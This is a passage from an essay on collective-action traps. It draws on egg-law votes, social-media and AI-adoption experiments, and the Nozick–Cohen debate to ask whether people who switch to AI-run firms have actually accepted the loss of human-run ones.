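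The strongest answer to the objection that people vote for rules without regard to what they will pay comes from California's egg laws. The law voters passed in 2008 took effect in 2015, and one estimate cited by Vukina and colleagues is that it raised the state's egg prices by about 22 per cent between 2014 and 2016. In 2018 voters passed a stricter law by a similar margin. They may not have connected the earlier price rise with the law, but there is no sign that paying more had turned most of them against it. In 1936, however, Californians rejected a measure against chain stores once advertising had made its cost plain.

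### The social-media trap

The egg studies compare votes with purchases. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked the same people both questions and measured the answers in dollars. They define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. In their experiment, more than 1,000 American college students said how much they would accept, or pay, for three versions of a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram.

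| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when the researchers ask other students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone taking part, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

In the first row, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, but that user would also have paid $24 to remove it from the whole campus. The two figures are consistent if being the only person without TikTok is about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Among users, 60 per cent would have been better off without TikTok on campus, and 46 per cent without Instagram. Users who wished the platform gone most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

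The same method showed that people valued smartphone maps whether or not others had them, so the questions themselves did not lead people to want a product gone. The direct survey answers did not consistently match the valuations. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60 per cent put a negative value on it, while for Instagram the survey figure was higher. A month's break that everyone takes together may also appeal to people who would not want the platform abolished.

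The collective break in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) was also conditional, and would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely were keener to be rid of the platform, which suggests that doubt did not inflate the result.

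Some people also use social media more than they want to because they find it hard to stop. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimate that addiction drives about a third of use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). An addicted user would welcome a limit on her own use even if everyone else carried on, while a trapped user wants a limit only if it also applies to the others.

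Unlike the students, clients of an AI-run accountancy practice do not fear missing out. But each client who leaves a human-run practice makes staying more expensive for the others. A client who would have paid £900 to stay might then prefer the AI-run practice, even though she would rather it had never opened.

### People who use AI and want less of it

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed its development. Many of them presumably use AI, but they can do so without hypocrisy, just as people can buy eggs from caged hens and vote to ban the cages. However, the survey did not include a price, and support for slower development is not the same as support for keeping people in charge of firms.

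In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues observed people paying for AI that they would rather nobody used. The researchers asked American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a $60 three-month subscription to a leading AI model, and gave some of them the subscription on those terms. Parents offered over 60 per cent more if 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than if 20 per cent did.

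The researchers also told half the parents about a trial in which students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20 per cent worse on later tests without it. Those parents became more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but offered as much for the subscription as the other parents did. Of those told about the trial, 57 per cent supported a world in which no student used AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

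The warning changed what parents wanted for everyone but barely changed what they bought, which suggests that information alone would not save human-run firms. In a second version of the experiment, which did not mention AI's short-term benefits, the warning had a somewhat larger effect on demand. The sample was also selective, since about half the people recruited failed a question about how the payments worked and did not continue.

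A parent who fears her child will fall behind is more like a firm's owner than one of its customers. An owner may buy an AI system because her rivals have one, and still vote for a rule that would stop them all from letting AI make their decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes owners in much the same position.

### Wilt Chamberlain's fans

Even if most buyers disliked the result, some philosophers would say that nobody had been wronged. Robert Nozick made the best-known argument for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine that wealth is distributed in whatever way they consider just, and that the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract giving him 25 cents from every ticket. Over a season, a million people gladly pay, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this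 way, so Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. He argues that to prevent it, a government would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money.

If human-run firms closed because clients moved to AI-run ones, Nozick's argument would apply with little change. The clients were entitled to the money they spent on fees, and the partners of the closed firms had no right to it.

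The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the fans agreed to less than Nozick supposes. Each paid 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and may not have considered that together they were giving one man $250,000 and the power over other people that comes with it. A fan who had considered this might have refused to pay, or might have wanted a tax on his earnings. Cohen also pointed out that the change affects people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, who will grow up in a society with a very rich man in it.

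The weak point in Cohen's reply is that people rarely foresee the combined effect of their choices, and we don't usually undo the choices for that reason. A couple who move to a village unintentionally help raise its house prices, but they still own their house. If a purchase were unfair whenever the buyer didn't foresee the combined effect, hardly any purchase would be fair. Cohen's argument about power is stronger, since people who never dealt with an AI-run firm may still have to live under its influence.

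Each of the 1,000 households would still switch even if it knew exactly what was coming. Nozick noted that people could keep up a pattern voluntarily only if they all wanted it above all else, knew which of their actions would upset it and could coordinate with people far away. He meant this as an objection to patterns, but it also explains why people who want a pattern may fail to keep it.

A contract would test how far Nozick and Cohen disagree. If all the households value human-run firms at $300, they could sign an agreement to stay with them that takes effect only if everyone signs. Each would gain $100 by signing, and Nozick could not object. If 600 households care and 400 do not, the 400 will not sign. Paying them $200 each to stay would cost the others $133 each, more than the $100 they stand to gain, so the 600 could keep the firms only by a law that made the 400 pay. Nozick would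 call that a violation of the minority's rights. A follower of Cohen could answer that, without the law, the minority's choices take something from the majority. The dispute is then about which group has to put up with the other's choices, and people's purchases cannot settle it.

### How to tell a trap from an accepted outcome

Researchers could ask each household in the table's two towns how much it would have to receive to buy only from human-run firms for a year while everyone else bought as they liked. In both towns the answer would be nearly $200. They could then ask what the household would pay, or want to receive, for the whole town to buy only from human-run firms. Households in the first town would pay up to $100, while those in the second would want to receive $100. Bursztyn and colleagues have shown that researchers can ask both kinds of question with real money, but nobody appears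 to have asked these questions about human-run firms.

Conditional pledges would be easier evidence to gather. The accountancy partners could ask clients to commit to paying £900 a year for five years, on the condition that at least 167 signed. If 170 signed, their earlier drift towards the AI-run practice would have been a poor guide to what they wanted. If fewer than 167 signed, the result would be harder to interpret, because some clients might have wanted the practice to stay open but hoped that others would sign.

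Votes would be better evidence if people had already paid the higher prices, as Californians had for eggs, or if the ballot stated them. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey in which residents of three states with cage-free laws were told what the law required, then asked how much they would need to save on eggs before they voted to repeal it. Researchers could ask the same about a town's rule favouring human-run firms. If residents needed only small savings, that would suggest they would have accepted losing those firms.

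People would count as having accepted AI-run firms if they knew which firms were AI-run, could still buy from human-run ones, had a real chance to act together, and chose not to. Their being content afterwards is weaker evidence, because people get used to what they have. A student who arrived in Ithaca ten years after the last passenger train would not have missed the service, but Kahn's neighbours might still have been right to want to keep it.
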